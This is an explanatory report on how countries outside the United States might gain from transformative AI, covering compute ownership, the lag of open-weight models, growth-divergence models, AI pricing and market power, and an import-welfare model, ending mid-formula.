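# How countries outside the United States could gain from transformative AI

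## What is transformative AI, and what would it mean for other countries to benefit?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on how a system's use affects production, wages and research, whatever its design. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, borrow a very similar definition from a paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They write that such a change might bring steeply rising output, falling wages, and faster scientific discovery as AI takes over research work.

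Britain industrialised first, and other places felt the change as buyers of its cloth, as growers of cotton for its mills or, in India's case, as a textile exporter that lost much of its trade to those mills. AI may spread in a similar way. American companies own most of the best models and most of the machines that run them, so most other countries are AI importers, meaning that their people and firms mainly use models that foreign companies own.

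No economy has yet gone through a change of that size because of AI, though by late 2026 it can do a good deal of expert work unaided. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. With safeguards off, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Cheaper models are also dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from a group that tracks the industry, cites researchers who used a freely downloadable Chinese model to turn newly published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

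The economic figures are much more modest. According to *AI's Economic Winners*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, about 16% of people in the countries Microsoft studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that the effects of generative AI had barely begun to show in US productivity. Forecasts differ enormously. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add no more than 0.66% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. In late 2025 Anthropic, a leading US developer, estimated that existing models could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8% a year. Both estimates were based on models much weaker than today's, so neither is a good guide to the effects of transformative AI.

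### Who owns the models and the machines

Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI, is the easiest part of the American lead to measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves under a fifth for everyone else. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the European Union has less than 5% of total high-performance compute. It adds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres appear to hold less computing power than one Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known sites in operation.

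The chips in a country may belong to a foreign company, as when an American company puts its chips in Finland. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that their share was 63% at the start of 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated as total compute has grown. Google alone owned about a quarter at the end of 2025, equivalent to some five million Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the unit of measurement. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or the foreign data centres they rent. Smuggling may explain much of the gap between this figure and the 10% above. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, around a third of the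 country's total AI compute.

Spending in 2026 supports the same conclusion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending this year, according to their own guidance (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, up 84% on a year earlier. The year's total is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of the money goes on warehouses and offices, but the total is still unusually large for private companies. In June, when the forecast for America's biggest technology firms was $670 billion, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it at about 2% of US national output.

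Despite this dominance, the United States cannot build its AI hardware alone. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the country has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

The lead in models is much smaller. For an AI importer, the most important comparison is between frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable computers can download and run. Most of the best frontier models are American and closed, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was about as large as the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5.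 In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at about three months.

The lag is longer on harder or less familiar tests. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks this October, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In May, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the leading American models. Its tests included two whose questions developers had not been able to train on. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) could widen the gap to nine months.

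Other measures make the gap look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. This is compatible with a lag of several months, since a few points near the top of a test may take a long time to gain. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that this Chinese open-weight model matched an American one within 93 days. It also reports that the Chinese model is 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on another index, so the American model it matched was evidently not the best.

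On this evidence, free models seem to trail the best models by four to eight months, with the longer figure for difficult work. So a country with no AI laboratory of its own can, if it has the chips, run a free model in December 2026 that is roughly as good as the best model of that spring or summer. But being close behind in quality has not brought Chinese companies anything near a proportionate share of the income. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

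### Three meanings of "benefit"

When people ask whether the rest of the world will benefit from AI, they may have any of three outcomes in mind.

One way a country could benefit is through higher absolute living standards, meaning that its people can afford more, live longer or work less than they would have if AI had stayed weak. This measure does not depend on the leading country's income.

Another possible meaning of benefit is a stable share of world income. Take a country that earns 2% of the world's income today. If its income doubles over twenty years while the world's quadruples, its people are twice as rich but its share falls to 1%. The smaller share matters because some things are in fixed supply. The country now bids for scarce chips, specialist doctors and its own coastal land against foreigners whose incomes have grown faster. It also has a smaller defence budget than its rivals.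 If the leader's growth kept accelerating, the country's share could keep shrinking for as long as the race lasted, even if its income rose every year.

The last is political independence, a government's ability to make its own decisions without a foreign state or company being able to punish it by cutting off something it needs. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that this is what many poorer countries are asking for when they talk about sharing the benefits of AI, and that giving them access can deepen their dependence. In a related argument aimed at richer countries, Phillips-Robins and colleagues say democracies should build more data centres because whoever hosts them will have a say in who controls AI and how people use it. Hosting probably gives a government less control than they suggest when a foreign company owns both the chips and the model, but a government with neither data centres nor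 models has even less.

A country can gain on the first count while losing on the other two. For example, a country might run its hospitals, schools and tax office on American models. Treatment and lessons would improve, and the tax office would find money it used to miss. But if the American economy grew three times as fast, and the US government could cut off the hospitals' software the same day it decided to, the country's government would be weaker even though its people were better off. Conversely, a government that banned foreign models would keep its freedom of action but forgo the better hospitals.

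The country that leads in AI will not necessarily gain the most in living standards. CFR notes that use of AI is fairly independent of its development. In Microsoft's figures for late 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top in the share of people using generative AI, while the United States ranked 24th. These figures count everyone who used AI at all, regardless of how much they benefited, so they are limited evidence of who gains most. They do show that a country can import AI without waiting to build its own laboratories. Average living standards also hide differences within each country, since output can soar while wages fall, and many people may be poorer even if their country is richer on average.

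### Four terms from economics

Buyers' surplus is the value buyers get from something beyond what they pay for it. If someone caught in the rain would pay 40 euros for a taxi home and the fare is 15, the surplus is 25 euros. National income statistics record only the 15-euro fare, which is one reason cheap digital services can do more good than the official figures show.

Economic rent is income above what it takes to bring a good, service or resource into use. For example, the only kiosk on a popular beach might bring in 80,000 euros a year after all costs except the owner's pay. If the most the owner could earn elsewhere is 30,000, they would keep the kiosk open for that amount. The other 50,000 is economic rent, and it exists because nobody else can open a kiosk there. A company whose AI model has no equal can earn rent in the same way, as can the owner of an unusually rich copper deposit.

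When something becomes cheaper, its complements, the things used with it, become more valuable. Cheap flights, for example, made hotel rooms in sunny towns more valuable because more people could reach them. If AI makes design and planning very cheap, the factories, power stations and mines that turn plans into goods may become the scarce inputs, and their owners could charge more.

The terms of trade are the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. If a fishing village sells fish to buy diesel, and a kilo of fish now buys two litres instead of one, the village is richer without catching more fish. AI can improve a country's terms of trade by making the services it imports cheaper, or worsen them by making the services it exports cheaper.

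### A country's net gain

With these terms, a rough sum gives the effect of foreign-owned AI on a country's living standards:

Net gain ≈ S + D + T + R − L

- S is the buyers' surplus on AI services, the difference between what the country's people, firms and public offices would pay for the AI they use and what they do pay.
- D is the value to the country of discoveries that others make with AI, such as a new drug or a better battery.
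- T is the tax that its government collects from foreign AI suppliers on their sales, profits or licence fees.
- R is the income that the country earns by selling the AI industry what it needs, from electricity and sites to minerals and machinery.
- L is the export earnings that it loses when foreign customers give AI the work they used to buy from it, for instance in call centres or translation.

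The terms in the formula can affect one another. Suppose a government taxes each sale of a foreign AI service and the supplier raises its price by the full amount of the tax. Economists call this complete pass-through. Pass-through is the share of a tax or cost change that shows up in the price buyers pay. The treasury's receipts rise, but buyers' surplus falls by at least as much, so the country has in effect taxed itself. If the supplier instead absorbs the tax out of its rent, the money comes from abroad.

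R and L should both be reduced somewhat. A power station that sells to a data centre had other customers before, so only the extra income is a gain. Similarly, call-centre workers who find new jobs recover part of what the country lost. The sum also leaves out dividends that the country's savers receive from shares in foreign AI companies, which could matter a lot to a rich country with large pension funds but hardly at all to a poor one.

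The formula covers only living standards, so two countries with the same total can have very different levels of independence. A country that gets most of its gain from S may depend on one or two foreign suppliers, and would quickly lose that gain if they refused to sell. Another may get the same amount from R because it dominates the supply of a mineral or machine that AI companies cannot operate without. CFR expects some countries of this second kind to have real leverage over the leaders, even if AI does little for the rest of their economies.

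## Could the leader pull so far ahead that other countries stop gaining?

In recent history, countries have roughly doubled their output every thirty years. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same ratio of size. If the United States produces eight times as much as Britain today, it would still produce eight times as much in a century. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that growth may stop being steady once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work.

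His reason is that labour is the one input a country cannot easily buy more of. It can spend this year's output on lorries, but not on millions of extra adult workers. With capable enough AI and robots, it could. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would keep rising. Davidson calls this superexponential growth and illustrates it with a simple equation:

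Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's output at the start, t is the time elapsed, and k is a constant for the strength of the feedback. Under this equation, the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose one economy starts at size 8 and another at size 1, and k is set so that the larger one initially grows at 3% a year.

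| Years passed | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 17 | 16 | 1.07 | 15 |
| 30 | 80 | 1.13 | 71 |
| 33 | 800 | 1.14 | about 700 |

After thirty years the larger economy has grown tenfold and the smaller one by about 13%, so both are richer but the gap between them is far wider. The larger economy's growth has not harmed the smaller one, because the larger economy's size does not enter the smaller one's equation. It has not helped either, because the example leaves out trade and the copying of technology.

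The equation cannot hold for long. It implies that the larger economy's output would become infinite a few months after the last row, but a real economy would run short of energy, land or materials first. It also starts the smaller economy at under 0.4% growth a year merely because it is small, and real countries don't grow that slowly just because they are small. But a gap can widen enormously even if size has no effect on growth. Davidson imagines two countries on the same accelerating path, one of them 50% bigger. At today's 3% growth, the bigger country is 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times bigger.

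Some recent theory suggests that growth could accelerate this sharply. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive when two feedbacks, better technology speeding up research and higher output paying for more of it, together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the wider literature, put more weight on physical production and conclude that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically, while automated research alone might not. On that view, a country with the best models but few robots might not pull away very fast.

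### Trading blocs and supply chains

The smaller economy does badly in the table because it is on its own. Davidson accepts that countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. Suppose the two economies in the example traded so closely that they grew as one economy of size 9, and shared the gains in proportion to their size. Both would be ten times their original size after about 27 years. The smaller one would have grown by 900%, compared with about 11% in the same time on its own. The larger one would reach that size only three years sooner than it would alone, so it could demand favourable terms.

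Trade also makes it harder for one country to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading with each other, they would be the larger bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks the United States could pull that far ahead, based on Britain's industrial revolution. In the figures Davidson uses, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70% of world output. China now produces about a fifth of world output, and the same calculation would give it two thirds.

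This is weak evidence for a forecast, because it comes from one country, whose rise took four centuries and still left 92% of world output elsewhere. A bloc is a more realistic candidate, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. An American ally's gains would then depend heavily on staying in the bloc. Davidson considers whether a bloc that had outgrown the world might split, with the larger part then outgrowing the smaller. He thinks a shared ideology could prevent this, but that gives the smaller members little assurance.

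A further objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other steps carried out around the world. Davidson replies that a leader might cut off trade anyway and accept the damage. Suppose the United States did so after passing half of world output, and every country's output fell to a third of its previous level. The American share would still be over half, and if its output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. The United States might also win a favourable deal just by threatening to cut off trade, or withdraw gradually and avoid any fall in output.

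But this reply holds only if everyone would suffer equally. A country that lost its source of advanced chips could be hit harder than the countries that make them, particularly if its growth came from running AI. The chipmaking countries would also lose American models, so it is hard to say which side would suffer more.

Davidson's greatest doubt is about copying, since countries behind the frontier can adopt technologies that others worked hard to discover. He concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean forbidding its companies from making many profitable sales abroad. In the short run, this policy would make every country poorer, including the leader, and he doubts that American politics would readily support it against other democracies. He thinks the most likely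 version is a US-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries.

Even an enormous lead might not last, because the leader's growth would slow once it had discovered most of what there is to discover, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson makes an exception for space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could keep its lead permanently.

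### When a head start lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, built a model to find out when an early lead fades and when it feeds on itself. There are two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader gets a head start of between three months and two years, after which the model follows the gaps between them in:

- technology, meaning how capable each bloc's AI is;
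- deployment, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does;
- hardware, meaning how much AI each bloc has the machines to run;
- ordinary capital, such as factories, in the versions where investment responds slowly.

Better AI encourages firms to use more of it, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Wider use also brings in extra income, which pays for more hardware and allows still wider use. The follower counteracts these effects by copying, investing and catching up.

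When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, two equations describe the contest once the head start has faded. With x for the technology gap and z for the deployment gap, and simpler letters than Sytsma's for two of the constants, they are:

rate of change of x = p·x + β·z

rate of change of z = ρ·x + q·z

A negative p or q means a gap shrinks by itself as the follower catches up. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. β is how much the leader's AI improves through use, and ρ is how much use grows as AI improves. The gaps close if p + q is below zero and p·q is greater than β·ρ, meaning that catching up is stronger than the feedback between use and improvement.

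In one of Sytsma's illustrations, p and q are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because p·q (0.0625) is greater than β·ρ (0.005). In another, p and q are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. Each gap would shrink quickly on its own, but the leader pulls away because p·q (0.04) is far less than β·ρ (0.81). If p is positive, the leader's AI speeds up its own improvement, which Sytsma likens to an intelligence explosion. The gap then always grows in this simple version, because q is always negative.

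Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can later protect the lead because the richer bloc can afford to build more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations of the model, drawing most of the constants at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of runs, the gap between the leader and the follower tended to narrow. In another 28% it tended to widen, but slowly, and after twenty years the leader's income was on average only 30% higher. In the remaining half, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower. That share ranged from 39% to 62% depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment.

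The overall result depends mostly on how likely self-reinforcing AI progress is, so it should not be read as a fifty-fifty chance of dominance. Sytsma drew p evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made progress self-reinforcing from the outset in over 60% of runs. The upper end of that range has no historical precedent. The self-reinforcing runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps, which implies that nearly four in five of them reached such a gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

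The simulations are more informative about timing. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. The most effective response was to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and their supply chains. At full strength, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of runs with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A milder response, limiting the use of the leader's AI in other markets, prevented the gap in at most 19% of runs, even without self-reinforcing progress.

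Few AI importers could restrict the leader's chip supply, and those that did might end up with worse AI themselves, as might everyone else who buys from the leader. Sytsma's model leaves out this effect because both blocs make the same single good and only capital flows between them. The follower therefore cannot buy cheap AI services, sell copper at a higher price, or specialise in work that AI does badly. Of the terms in the rough sum for a country's net gain, only D, the value of discoveries made elsewhere, has a counterpart in the model, which is the follower's ability to catch up. Sytsma acknowledges that exports of AI-intensive products might benefit both blocs, and that the follower might then have less reason to develop its own.

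The results also concern only the gap, so they don't show whether the follower's own income rises or falls. If the two countries started with equal incomes, and the follower grew at 3% a year and the leader at about 30%, then after twenty years the leader would be a hundred times richer than the follower, but the follower would be 80% richer than at the start.

### Why most economists expect much slower growth

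Most economists expect growth far below 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. Their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. They also considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do almost all industrial tasks faster than people. Even then, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

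If the United States grew at 3.5% a year for 25 years and everyone else grew at 2.5%, the US share of world output would rise from a quarter to about 30%, a noticeable shift but far from domination.

The economists pointed out that power stations, chip plants and data centres take years to build, and that electrification took decades to raise productivity. They also expected work that still needed people to slow the rest. AI has advanced a good deal since the survey closed, but this has limited bearing on the survey's findings because, according to the working paper on it, the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it would arrive.

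The same disagreement explains much of the spread among published estimates. The estimates collected in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, range from about 1% to 45% extra US output after ten years. All of them assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. The Council also cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45% every year, but it leaves that case out of its analysis.

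History supports the economists' view as long as robots remain well behind the best AI models. But it is weak evidence about an economy in which robots build more robots, because no earlier technology could replace human labour in general.

### Living standards and security

Incomes can rise in both rich and poor countries even as the gap between them widens. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a 2026 essay published by the funder Coefficient Giving, notes that Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. British incomes have risen more than tenfold since 1800, so Mali's have roughly doubled, which is a miserable gain for two centuries.

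In the essay's model, developing countries get the same boost from AI as the leaders, but ten years later. One reason for the delay is that cheap labour makes robots a poor investment. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but not one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. In the central scenario, average incomes in developing countries after 25 years are higher than at the start, but only about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. As the essay concedes, the assumption that poor countries eventually get the full boost is probably too generous, because many never fully adopted the technologies of earlier industrial revolutions.

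Other countries could stop gaining if the leader refuses to sell to them, because they would lose the AI services and new products that would have raised their living standards. If the leader sells freely, they can grow richer while falling behind it. Even with open trade, though, losses on their own exports could outweigh their gains.

Security is different, because the protection an army provides depends on the strength of the army it may have to face. In the earlier example of economies of size 8 and 1, if the larger one spends 3% of its output on defence, the smaller one would need to spend 24% to match it, roughly a wartime effort. Once the ratio reaches 71 to 1, the smaller one would need to spend more than twice its entire output, even though its people are 13% richer than before.

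Sytsma calculates that if the leader's output were a hundred times the follower's, a leader that put a tenth of its income into AI hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output on it each year. In *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, Davidson expects superintelligence to increase American military power enormously, and advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use their influence while the United States still needs them against China. Sytsma is less sure that wealth would bring military dominance, which would depend on deterrence, institutions and the leader's choices.

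## How much of the value of a cheap AI service stays with the country that buys it?

If the leading country's companies sell AI freely abroad, how much an importing country gains depends on the price they charge. A supplier with no rivals can charge customers much of what its service is worth to them. A country could therefore use AI everywhere and be only slightly better off.

### One service at several prices

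Suppose a country's demand for an AI service is:

Q = 100 − p

A country buys Q units of an AI service from a foreign supplier at a price of p per unit. Nobody buys at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 adds one buyer. Each unit costs the supplier 10 to provide, mostly in chips and electricity.

If several suppliers offer the same service, they undercut one another until the price is close to 10, and the country buys 90 units. The buyer willing to pay the most would have paid almost 100 and so saves almost 90, while the last buyer saves almost nothing. The average saving is 45, so the buyers' surplus is 90 × 45 = 4,050.

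A single supplier would maximize its profit, (p − 10) × (100 − p), by charging 55, halfway between 10 and 100. The country now buys 45 units at an average saving of 22.5, so buyers gain 1,012.5. The supplier makes 45 on each unit, and this profit of 2,025 leaves the country. The other 1,012.5 of the original surplus is lost, because 45 people who would have paid more than the service costs to supply now go without it.

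A rival can limit what buyers pay even if its service is worse. Suppose every buyer thinks the rival's service is worth 15 less per unit, and the rival sells at its cost of 10. The better supplier will then lose its customers if it charges more than 25.

| Suppliers | Price | Units bought | Buyers' surplus | Profit sent abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, equally good | 10 | 90 | 4,050 | 0 |
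| One, with a slightly worse rival | 25 | 75 | 2,812.5 | 1,125 |
| One, with no rival | 55 | 45 | 1,012.5 | 2,025 |

Competition also determines who benefits when AI becomes cheaper to run. If the unit cost falls from 10 to 2, competing suppliers cut the price by the full 8, while the single supplier cuts it by only 4, from 55 to 51, and keeps the other 4.

The example leaves out taxes, which could return some of the profit to the buying country. It also leaves out the cost of training the model. A company that always sold at its running cost of 10 could never pay to train its next model, so the amount it charges above that cost is not all economic rent.

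### What has happened to prices

AI companies mostly bill by the token, a unit of text about three quarters the length of an English word. They charge more for the tokens a model writes (output), including its reasoning, than for those it reads (input). Newer models often reason at much greater length, so the price of a task can rise even as the price of a token falls.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing whole tests. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming by the lowest price any provider charged. Among models offering the best value at the time, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Among all models, the fall was slower by almost a factor of two. The rate also varied with difficulty. On the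 science test, the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range of five to ten. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell to about a third over those eight months. According to the essay, small models trained on the answers of larger ones tend to do better on tests than in other work, so the cost of useful work may fall more slowly than these figures suggest.

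Other estimates measure the price per token. Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year at a fixed level of performance, but its method does not count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Both rates are much slower than a five-fold annual fall, probably because the models in each class also improve.

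The best models, meanwhile, have become more expensive. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded it as flagship this autumn, is listed at $10 for input (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November at $8 and $40, the same price as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Willison, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*). That is 4.6 times the input price of the standard GPT-5.2 a year earlier and nearly three times the output price. But OpenAI also sold a Pro version of GPT-5.2 at $21 and $168, so a customer who wanted the very best model paid more per token then than now.

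OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each sell a small, low-end model for $0.10 and $0.50, one eightieth of the price of the most expensive models.

A model's price per token may not show how much it costs to use. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same price per token, but Willison reports that running one standard set of tests cost $13,129 with Fable 5.1 and $5,324 with Astra. Companies can also change how a model divides text into tokens. When Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 5, the same document took 42% more tokens than before in English, 33% more in Spanish and hardly any more in Mandarin. The price per token stayed the same, so English and Spanish speakers paid more for the same text.

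### What users spend

Heavy users now spend much more on AI because many rely on agents, which work through long tasks on their own and use far more tokens than a conversation does. Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Willison calculates that an engineer who used two tools to the limit would spend $36,000 a year on them, about 11% of the median pay package of Uber's US software engineers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month.

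These figures are for some of the world's heaviest users, and Uber's is a ceiling. An ordinary subscription costs $20 a month. For a worker in Lilongwe who earns $2,000 a year, that would be 12% of their pay, a larger share than Uber's ceiling is of its engineers' pay.

Some buyers pay far less than the list price. In June, Willison was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each and using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each. If such plans lose money, the companies' investors are paying for part of the buyers' surplus, including that of buyers outside the United States. Any such subsidy could end quickly, and the plans are already closed to companies as large as Uber.

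### Why the best model gets dearer as each ability gets cheaper

Developers make the most capable AI models better partly by making them larger and letting them reason for longer, which raises the cost of each task. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models on their tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. On the science test, roughly half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per run.

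Once a model has reached a new level of capability, companies find cheaper ways to match it. They train smaller models on the large one's answers, teach models to reason more briefly and write more efficient software to run them. Better chips also lower costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods cut costs about threefold a year, more than either hardware or competition did.

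Suppose the best model of 2026 can audit a company's accounts for $100. If the cost of that ability falls by 80% a year, a tax office that is satisfied with the 2026 standard will pay $4 for the same audit in 2028. If the cost of using the best model triples each year, a tax office that always wants the best will pay $900 in 2028, though for better work.

The difference matters most where someone else is using AI against the buyer. A bank defending its network needs better AI if attackers have it, and a tax office might too if companies use the newest models to hide their profits. For uses like these, an importer may have to keep paying the price of the best models. A pupil learning fractions, by contrast, does not need a better AI tutor just because pupils abroad have one.

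### Rival suppliers and open-weight models

Competition has been fierce this year, especially for small models. In June, OpenAI's smallest model cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. OpenAI cut these prices by 80% at the end of July, and by the autumn the model's successor cost $0.10 and $0.50. The price of Anthropic's cheapest model also fell to $0.10 and $0.50, from $1 and $5. OpenAI credited the July cut to efficiency, but it reported saving only 20% on serving costs. The gap suggests either that the old price was well above cost or that OpenAI gave up profit to win customers.

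Competition also affects how companies sell their best models. Anthropic had planned to remove its best model, Fable 5, from its monthly plans and sell it only by the token. In July it decided to keep the model in its $100 and $200 plans, and Willison attributes the change mainly to a strong new model from OpenAI.

The table compares several models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, using scores and prices that Willison collected in October and November.

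| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Index score | Cost of running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 58 | $8,708 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | 55 | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 53 | $5,324 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 53 | $13,129 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2 / $10 | 53 | $2,407 |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | about 36 | no figure |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model whose weights Moonshot promised to release by early November, came within three points of the leader on one index at half the price per token. It does worse on at least one other index, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models. It still serves as the slightly worse rival in the worked example. An American company can charge extra for a better model, but the extra can't be much more than the difference is worth to the customer.

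The price of a model can stay above the cost of running it even when its weights can be downloaded. The previous model, Kimi K3, takes up 1.56 terabytes and needs a large, expensive server. Under its licence, any business that sells access to AI models and has revenue above $20 million a year also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Soon after Moonshot released the weights in July, seven companies were offering the model through one online marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's price. Smaller open-weight models are easier to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that in late 2025 open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium levels of performance, while most of the highest-scoring models were closed.

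Some of this year's low prices are also temporary or conditional. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 but scheduled those prices to double on 1 December. Meta offered one of its models at $1.25 and $4.25, or at $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. A hospital or school system that accepted the lower prices would be giving Meta data that may be worth more than the discount.

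### Athey and Scott Morton's model of imported AI

The worked example counts only buyers and the supplier. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, also include the workers AI replaces. They treat AI as an input that a country imports and vary the seller's market power.

They begin with a standard trade model. A country has two industries, both of which sell at fixed world prices, and one of them uses AI. The effect of AI's price on national income is then:

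change in income ÷ change in AI's price = −M

M is the amount of AI the country imports. If the country imports 1,000 units and the price falls by $1 per unit, it has about $1,000 more to spend. National income therefore always rises as AI gets cheaper, although in this model one group's wages rise and another's fall.

The main model has no exports, so both industries sell only at home. In one industry, such as accountancy, many firms offer slightly different services. A firm that adopts AI no longer needs any unskilled workers, such as bookkeeping clerks. The clerks move to the other industry, such as care work, which pushes down wages there.

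The foreign supplier can charge the accountancy firms a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee for using AI at all. AI companies already charge both ways, by the token and by subscription. The usage fee raises the cost of each set of accounts, and therefore its price. The access fee makes it harder for a firm to cover its fixed costs, so fewer firms survive and customers have less choice. Both fees go abroad, whereas the clerks' wages used to stay in the country.

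Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in one expression for living standards with AI, divided by living standards without it:

(m₀ / m₁)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)^(1+α/(σ−1))

- m₀ and m₁ are the cost of one unit of accountancy before and after AI.
- F is a fixed fee that each firm pays at home, and φ is the access fee it pays abroad.
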